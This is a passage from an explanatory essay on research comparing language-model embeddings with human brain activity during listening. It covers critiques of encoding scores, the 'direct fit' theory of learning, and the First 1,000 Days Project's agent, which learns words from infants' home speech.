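The next part of the argument concerns what happens after a word. GPT-2 gives every possible next word a probability p, from which the researchers calculated two quantities:

uncertainty = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible words

surprise = −log p(actual word)

GPT-2 gave "monkeys" a probability of 0.82, so the word's surprise, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, was 0.20. A word with a probability of 0.01 would have a surprise of 4.6. The patients' brain activity was higher before a word when GPT-2's prediction was less uncertain, and higher about 400 milliseconds after a word when it was more surprising. Uncertainty and surprise are related, so the researchers controlled for each when testing the other.

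The brain's response to surprising words agrees with decades of earlier work and is better supported than the claim about activity before a word. But the brain could respond this way without having picked out a particular word in advance, because an unexpected word may be harder to fit into the sentence once it arrives.

The last part of the argument is that the brain represents words in context. Contextual embeddings predicted activity at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, including 71 where GloVe had failed. When the researchers averaged GPT-2's embeddings over all uses of a word, the advantage over GloVe disappeared. Swapping embeddings between different uses of the same word also lowered the scores substantially. This is strong evidence that the recorded activity depends on context, as the experiments with shuffled stories had suggested for many of the same regions.

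The researchers also did the reverse, training a neural network to identify words from brain activity. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect discrimination. Around 150 milliseconds after a word began, the AUC was 0.74 with GPT-2's embeddings and 0.68 with GloVe's. Random embeddings also scored 0.68, so GloVe's information about meaning gave no visible advantage at that point.

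These results do not show that GPT-2 fits the brain because both predict the next word. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) found that the representations within a language model that best predicted future words were worse models of the brain than others. They argue that language models fit brain data because the models capture many features of language, including features useful for tasks other than prediction.

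Some of those features can be trivial. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) describes how models trained only on text could predict activity in the auditory cortex. The models' embeddings contain information about word length, and longer written words tend to have more sounds. When her group removed that information, the models could no longer predict the auditory activity. Researchers spotted the problem because they already knew a lot about the auditory cortex. In a less familiar region, they might have mistaken the fit for a discovery about meaning.

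### How good is a good score?

Encoding scores are often small. In *Aligning brains into a shared space improves their alignment*, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings from eight patients who heard the same podcast. They estimated the patients' shared responses and used them to reduce the noise in each patient's signal. The average encoding score, measured as a correlation, rose from 0.188 to 0.257, a gain of 37 per cent. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so it was still only 6.6 per cent, up from 3.5 per cent.

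The 93 per cent of variance left unexplained includes electrical noise and brain activity unrelated to the story, which no model of the words could predict, so it doesn't measure how much of the brain's language processing the model misses. If a fraction q of the signal's variance is a consistent response to the story, even a perfect model can only reach a correlation of √q. A score of 0.257 is close to the ceiling of 0.32 if q is 10 per cent, but poor against the ceiling of 0.71 if q is 50 per cent, so it is hard to judge without an estimate of the noise. The 37 per cent gain came from better use of the recordings, not from a better language model.

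The way researchers divide their data into training and test sets also matters, because brain signals change gradually. If a test word comes right after a training word, a regression can do well without capturing anything about language. In his *Open reviews* (2025), Nastase agreed with Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues that random divisions had undermined two main results of an influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues. He warned readers not to dismiss all encoding models as a result, and wrote that his work with Hasson, including the 2022 paper, had used unbroken stretches of data.

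The 2022 paper's methods section contradicts this. It describes the encoding data as "randomly split", and reports unbroken stretches only for the analysis that identified words from brain activity. If that description is right, some of the encoding scores may be too high. The problem is probably smaller in ECoG than in fMRI, whose signal changes more slowly. It also can't account for the whole early effect, since Azizpour and colleagues kept training and test data apart in time and still found it.

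### Conversations and layers

The group has since moved from studying a podcast to studying live conversation. In *A shared model-based linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts* (2024), Zada, Goldstein and colleagues recorded five pairs of people talking face to face, with electrodes in both people's brains. Contextual embeddings accounted for the coupling between the speaker's and listener's brain activity better than the other models they tried. This makes it more likely that the coupling involves the meaning of words in context, though the evidence is still correlational.

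For a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2025), Goldstein, Wang and colleagues recorded about 100 hours of patients' everyday conversations and compared their brain activity with embeddings from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Whisper has embeddings for the sound of speech as well as for words, and Schain and Goldstein report that both kinds are linearly related to brain activity. According to the summary *Neural Alignment via Speech Embeddings*, the order in which brain areas matched the embeddings differed between listening and speaking. In listeners, speech embeddings first matched activity in auditory areas, and language embeddings then matched activity in the inferior frontal gyrus. In speakers, the inferior frontal gyrus came first, followed by the motor cortex and then the auditory areas, as the speakers heard themselves.

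*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) is also about timing. The researchers fitted a separate encoding model for every combination of electrode, delay and layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and also examined Meta's Llama 2. In Broca's area, a language region in the frontal lobe, the deeper the layer, the later the brain activity it matched.

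An outside group, Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025), confirmed this pattern in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*. They compared 17 language models with the brain activity of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. Early layers again fitted early responses best, and deeper layers fitted later ones. The match depended on the model's size and on how much context it received. It appeared both in transformers, the same type of network as GPT-2, and in recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time.

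The ordering is thus one of the better-supported findings in this line of work, but it is less clear how much it shows about the calculations involved. Any system that gradually combines words into larger meanings would probably process simple features before complex ones, so two systems could share this order and otherwise work very differently.

### Rules and learned representations

Hasson sees these results as a challenge to the idea that the brain uses language by applying a compact set of grammatical rules. Goldstein and colleagues argued in 2022 that every such rule has many exceptions, which depend on context, dialect and genre. Language models handle the exceptions by learning from a vast number of examples, an approach related to what Hasson calls direct fit. Goldstein and colleagues described the transformer's design as biologically infeasible and did not suggest that the brain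 is a transformer. A transformer processes many words in parallel, whereas people mostly take them in one after another. They also wrote that language models cannot "generate new meaningful ideas", which was a fair description of GPT-2 but is no longer true of the strongest models.

Hasson and his co-authors, including the linguist Adele Goldberg, go further in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026). A population code represents information by a pattern of activity across many neurons, so no single neuron stands for "noun" or "past tense". Nastase and colleagues argue that embeddings work in much the same way, with grammar, meaning and context all contributing to one long list of numbers. They think that refining symbolic theories will not explain how language emerges from such codes, and that the field needs new kinds of theory.

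The case against rules as the starting point for learning is fairly strong, since language models learn grammar without anyone programming it in, but the case against rules as a description of what a brain or a model has learned is weaker. The 2022 paper notes that researchers can recover the tree structure of sentences from a language model's embeddings. A grammar may therefore still accurately summarize part of what the embeddings contain, even if neither the model nor the brain stores it as a list of rules. Encoding scores can't settle this, because a regression can use grammatical information in an embedding however the brain holds that information.

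## Learning from everyday experience, and the First 1,000 Days Project

Hasson proposes "direct fit" as a way the brain could handle new sentences without starting from grammatical rules. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue that brains and artificial neural networks both learn by gradually adjusting an enormous number of connections until their responses suit the examples they encounter, without having to discover simple rules behind those examples. They compare this to evolution, which produced wings and eyes without any understanding of flight or optics. The name adapts "direct perception", the psychologist James Gibson's term for the idea that animals pick up the information they need for action without first reconstructing the world in their heads.

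### Interpolation and extrapolation

The argument depends on the difference between interpolation, which estimates a new case from known cases around it, and extrapolation, which goes beyond the known cases. Suppose someone knows many values of the sine function between −5 and 5, but not the formula. To estimate sin(1.1), they can average sin(1.0), which is 0.841, and sin(1.2), which is 0.932. The result, 0.887, is close to the true value of 0.891. They can't do the same for sin(9), because they have no known values around 9. The nearest known value, sin(5), is −0.959, while sin(9) is 0.412.

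Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,600 adjustable weights on 10,000 examples from this range. It predicted new values well between −5 and 5 but failed outside that range. They then replaced the curve outside the range with a random walk, which follows no formula. The same kind of network, trained on 30,000 examples between −15 and 15, fitted the whole curve, whereas the sine formula would have been useless beyond 5. They conclude that a learner that samples the world widely enough seldom needs to extrapolate. But the researchers chose both curves, so the demonstration can't show whether language is more like the sine wave or the random walk.

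"Direct Fit to Nature" lists five conditions for direct fit. The world must have a stable structure, and the learner must sample it densely and widely. The learner also needs many adjustable weights, a useful goal to optimise, and some way to limit fitting to noise. Earlier work by others shows why the first condition matters. A network that generalises when trained on correctly labelled pictures can also memorise the same pictures almost perfectly with randomly shuffled labels, but it then does no better than guessing on new ones.

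"Densely" is the hardest condition to define. One of the paper's main examples is FaceNet, a face-recognition network that describes each face with 128 numbers and learned from 200 million images of 8 million people. Covering every combination of just two values per number would take far more images, 2¹²⁸ or about 3 × 10³⁸. FaceNet can only work because real faces fill a tiny part of that space, or because the network's design favours the right kind of guess. Hasson and colleagues allow for both, but doing so makes the quantity of experience less important than "dense" suggests and leaves room for the built-in biases their opponents have always argued for.

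Those opponents include Noam Chomsky, who held that children hear too little language, with too little correction, to learn grammar without inborn knowledge of it. Hasson and colleagues reply that nobody has measured the input well enough to call it poor, and that a child may hear several million words a year. They accept that evolution has shaped the newborn brain's wiring and the body it controls, but they doubt that the brain needs specific inborn knowledge, such as rules of grammar.

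Outside research on vision has given the idea some support. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* concludes from simulations that direct fit is "a viable strategy for learning how to see".

Hasson and colleagues did not think direct fit explained all of human thought. People also look for general rules that hold in unfamiliar situations, and in 2020 mathematics seemed out of reach for direct-fit models. It no longer is, which could mean either that direct fit can do more than they expected or that newer training methods have added something to it. Hasson and colleagues also left open how explicit knowledge arises from billions of fitted connections.

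### The gap between children and AI

An obvious objection is that language models learn from far more text than any child hears. The Information Bottleneck's *Language, Cognition, and the Limits of LLMs* (2026), a podcast with Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, gives figures of about 100 million words for a child and trillions for a model, at least 10,000 times as many. Laura Schulz, a cognitive scientist at MIT, compared the difference to that between the population of Tokyo and the number of people in the room, according to MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*. If a network needs that much text, its success is little evidence that a child could learn the same way.

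Hasson has argued in print that current AI learns from the wrong kind of experience as well as from too much of it. In the 2020 paper, he and his co-authors described most artificial networks as disembodied. A child who reaches for a cup finds out at once whether the movement worked, and other people supply the names of things and examples of grammatical sentences. They suggested that giving networks a body and ways to interact with one another might narrow the gap. In 2026 he and his colleagues added development as another difference. Companies train models on hundreds of billions of pieces of text, often repeating the same material, while children learn from speech in the order they hear it, together with sights and social contact.

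Listing these differences doesn't show which ones matter. One way to find out is to build a learner with some of a child's advantages and see how much it learns. That requires a record of what a particular child heard, and few such records existed. "We have big theories, but evidence too small to support them," Hasson said in an interview for *Brains, Machines, Models*, published by the Italian Institute of Technology's IIT OpenTalk.

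### Recording fifteen homes

The First 1,000 Days Project set out to make such a record, following the example of Deb Roy's Speechome Project, which documented one child's first three years. Hasson runs the Princeton project with Hadas Raviv and Liat Hasenfratz of the Princeton Neuroscience Institute and Casey Lew-Williams of Princeton's psychology department. Raviv and Hasson devised the modelling, and Hasenfratz and Lew-Williams designed the ethical safeguards and behavioural data collection.

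For *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026) used cameras and microphones to record 17 infants in 15 homes, mostly in New Jersey, for 12 to 14 hours a day between February 2022 and May 2025. The median home contributed 944 days. The recordings total about 1.18 million hours, but this counts each of 132 devices separately, so the families spent much less time than that on camera. Software then picked out speech near the child, which left between 2,000 and 6,000 hours for each infant. The researchers found that each household had its own stable vocabulary, which occasional recordings failed to capture.

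Parents could have any recording deleted, and the researchers waited two weeks before processing new material to give them time to ask. The families made 101 requests, covering 297 hours. Payment went into a college savings account for the child. When the children turn 18, the researchers will contact them again, and each can have the whole record deleted. These measures are a serious attempt to address a baby's inability to consent, although deletion at 18 would not undo research that had already used the recordings.

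The recordings stopped slightly early because money ran short. Wellcome Leap, the McGregor Girand Charitable Endowment and several Princeton programmes funded the modelling work.

### The learning agent

*Science* published the modelling study in November 2026, as Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reported in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*. For the March preprint, *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate neural network on the speech around each of eight children. Each network, which they call a learning agent, starts with random weights and has three parts.

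The encoder divides continuous speech into 20-millisecond slices and sorts them into 512 groups, which nobody defines in advance. During training, the researchers hide 80 per cent of the input features, and the encoder predicts the groups of the missing slices from the rest. Neighbouring slices in the same group then merge into one longer unit.

Like a language model, the decoder predicts the next unit from the preceding ones, but its units are snippets of sound instead of pieces of text. The lexicon is a growing list of the words whose sounds the decoder can reliably predict.

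Training follows the order of the recordings. It begins at a simulated age of two months with two hours of speech a day, increasing to eight hours by 14 months. The decoder learns very slowly at first, so that the sound units can stabilize before it looks for patterns in them. Every agent follows the same assumed schedule of waking hours, so the simulated days don't exactly match the days the child lived through. For three of the children, the recorded speech ran out after 14 to 20 simulated months.

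At the end of each day, the researchers draw a sample of speech from earlier days, favouring recent ones, and replay it to the agent many times. With 25 exposures in all, a day with eight hours of new speech also includes 24 passes through eight hours of old speech, or 192 hours of replay. At the end of each week, they test the agent on the following week's speech before training it on that speech.

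### Results for eight children

The most detailed results are for a child the researchers call Coral. After 24 simulated months, her agent had units that corresponded to 38 of the 39 English phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. The exception was the sound in the middle of "measure", which was too rare to be learned. The eight agents learned 37.5 phonemes on average, mostly within 12 to 15 months. The test was fairly lenient, since a phoneme counted as learned once 30 per cent of its occurrences fell into units that mostly represented it.

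Raviv and colleagues compared the agents' vocabularies with monthly checklists on which caregivers marked the words their child understood. The comparison used 649 words. Coral understood 97 of them at 12 months, and her agent's count grew at a similar pace. The agent learned several thousand words by 24 months, including those outside the checklist. To compare all eight pairs, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each child's and each agent's word counts, and measured how many days apart each pair reached 10 per cent of the list, 20 per cent, and so on up to 90. The average difference was 22 days.

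The researchers also retrained Coral's agent with less speech. With 10 per cent of the daily amount, slightly under an hour, it learned none of the listed words by 24 months. With 30 per cent it learned 80 words, and with 70 per cent it learned about nine-tenths as many as with the full amount. They conclude that dense recordings are essential for modelling how a child learns.

### What the agent learned

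An agent that receives only sound cannot learn what "dog" refers to. Raviv and colleagues define learning a word as predicting its sounds in context. A person who listened to Finnish radio for long enough might learn to do this for common words without understanding any of them. The caregivers, however, reported comprehension, so the two curves in the comparison measure different abilities. Recognising a word's sound probably does help a child learn its meaning.

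The scoring was also generous. A word counted as correctly predicted if the decoder's confidence held up over 90 per cent of its length, and as learned after 15 such successes. The transcript supplied the starting point of each word, so the test doesn't show that the agent could find where words begin. Under the published rules, a word could pass with confidence steady at 0.2, which is about 100 times better than a random choice among 512 units but still low. Because successes accumulate over the weeks, a very common word could also qualify with a low success rate. Raviv and colleagues report that reasonable changes to these thresholds did not alter the main results.

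Home recordings are full of noise, echoes and people talking over one another, so the researchers replaced the original audio with synthetic speech. They transcribed the recordings automatically and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud. Each household's version used eight adult female voices, with one matched to the mother's for 30 per cent of the passages. This kept the words and their order but removed the natural melody of speech and most of the differences between speakers, which must have made the phonemes much easier to find. Raviv and colleagues criticise earlier models for starting from text, but their own input had also passed through text, using speech software that had already learned the language. They acknowledge that clean speech simplifies the problem and name realistic noise as a next step.

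The agent also has no way to tell which words deserve attention. *Eye contact may act as a learning "switch" for babies' brains* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of infants in Britain and Singapore suggesting that eye contact helps them choose which words to learn, possibly by aligning their brain activity with the speaker's. That would connect word learning with the coupling Hasson studies in adults. Raviv and colleagues list the lack of social context as a limitation and plan to add gestures and facial expressions, according to Kuznetsova-Fantoni. But the agent's success with sound alone suggests that a learner can pick up the sound patterns of words without a body or social interaction, two things Hasson thinks current AI lacks.

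### How much of the match was built in

The close agreement between child and agent is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used each child's vocabulary to adjust three settings in that child's agent.

The first was how often the agent updated its weights. The total number of updates by a given age is:

updates = hours of speech so far × exposures × updates per hour

For each child, they set the number of updates per hour so that the agent would have made about 100,000 updates by the age at which the child understood 50 words. They set the decoder to begin learning quickly at the age when the child knew about half the list. Finally, they tried 25, 30, 35 and 40 exposures and kept the number that gave the best match.

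The children reached the halfway point between about 12 and 22 months of age, and the agents closely reproduced these ages. Much of this agreement was built in, because the researchers had timed each decoder to that same milestone. The steepness of the curves is more informative, because the decoder's learning rate rose equally sharply in every agent. The agents only partially captured the differences in steepness between children.

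Differences in the amount of speech are unlikely to have produced the spread on their own. The most talkative home had only 43 per cent more words per hour than the quietest, and all the agents followed the same schedule of waking hours. Raviv and colleagues interpret the three settings as differences in the children's "nature", interacting with the "nurture" in the recordings. They may be right, but adjusting a setting can reproduce a difference without identifying its cause. A stronger test would fix the settings using a child's first few months and then predict the rest, or train one child's agent on another child's recordings.

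Part of the children's data was also an estimate. Caregivers stopped reporting comprehension at 16 months, and the researchers extended the curve from there. The usual S-shaped curve has the form:

words known = 649 / (1 + e^(−S(age − T)))

T is the age at which the child knows half the words, and S is the steepness. For Coral, the researchers' curve gives 91 words at 12 months and 632 at 24, which implies T = 16.0 months and S = 0.45 per month. So the reports covered roughly the lower half of her curve, and the researchers used the formula to fill in the upper half. For the slowest child, reporting stopped about six months before the estimated halfway point. For three children, the researchers also extended the agent's curve. The 22-day figure is therefore a difference between fitted curves, parts of which are not based on observations.

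Some of the evidence doesn't depend on this fitting. One design, starting from random weights, found nearly all the phonemes and many words in eight different homes. Raviv and colleagues also report strong agreement in the order in which nouns were learned. Word frequency may explain some of this agreement, since children tend to learn common words early and the rule of 15 successes also favours those words.

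### Less speech or less training

The experiment with 10 per cent of the speech is striking, but it would be odd if children learned the same way. If they did, a two-year-old who heard nearly an hour of speech every day would understand none of the words on the list. The result may reflect how much data this agent needs more than what children need.

It may also reflect too little training. By the formula above, an agent with a tenth of the speech makes a tenth of the updates, unless the researchers compensate. The decoder switches to faster learning after a certain number of updates, so an agent with little speech might not have reached that point by 24 months. Raviv and colleagues don't mention adjusting the settings for these tests. Giving the agent 10 per cent of the speech but the full number of updates would distinguish between the two explanations.

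An earlier model from New York University learned from much less data. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained it on video covering about 1 per cent of one child's waking hours, and it learned to link words to pictures, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Teaching AI to learn language like a human child*. Raviv and colleagues object that such models do not have to find words in continuous sound. The objection is fair, but Vong's model learned something about what words refer to, which Raviv's did not. The amount of data a learner needs seems to depend heavily on which part of the language-learning problem it has to solve.

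### Replay or repetition

Apart from the amount of speech, replay had the largest effect of anything the researchers varied. Coral's agent struggled to learn words with one to five exposures. About 25 to 30 were enough, and more added little. Raviv and colleagues connect this with the theory that the sleeping brain reactivates recent experiences and gradually works them into long-term memory. They cite recordings of such reactivation in the hippocampus and evidence that sleep helps infants generalise the meanings of new words.

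The brain may well do this, but the experiment doesn't show that the agent needed anything like sleep. Artificial networks usually need to go over their training data many times, and the researchers describe the result as showing that repetition is critical. Cutting the exposures from 25 to one also cuts the number of updates to a twenty-fifth, unless the researchers compensated for this. In a separate test, updating the weights more often sped up word learning, which suggests that the amount of training matters.

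The amount of replay also doesn't look much like a night's sleep. To fit 192 hours of speech into 12 hours, a child's brain would have to replay it at 16 times normal speed all night. Replay in animals runs faster than the original experience, but nobody has shown that infants replay speech on this scale. Counting replays also changes the comparison with industrial models. Coral's home supplied about 10 million words a year, and 25 exposures to each would make 250 million presentations, more than Linzen's estimate of all the words a child needs.

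Replay could still have a special benefit, because mixing in older speech protects what a network has already learned, which new material can overwrite. Researchers could test this by giving one agent 25 passes through each day's speech before moving to the next day, and another the usual replay of earlier days, with the same number of updates for both. If the second agent learned more, spreading the repetition over time would matter, as theories of sleep and memory predict. Raviv and colleagues report no such comparison.
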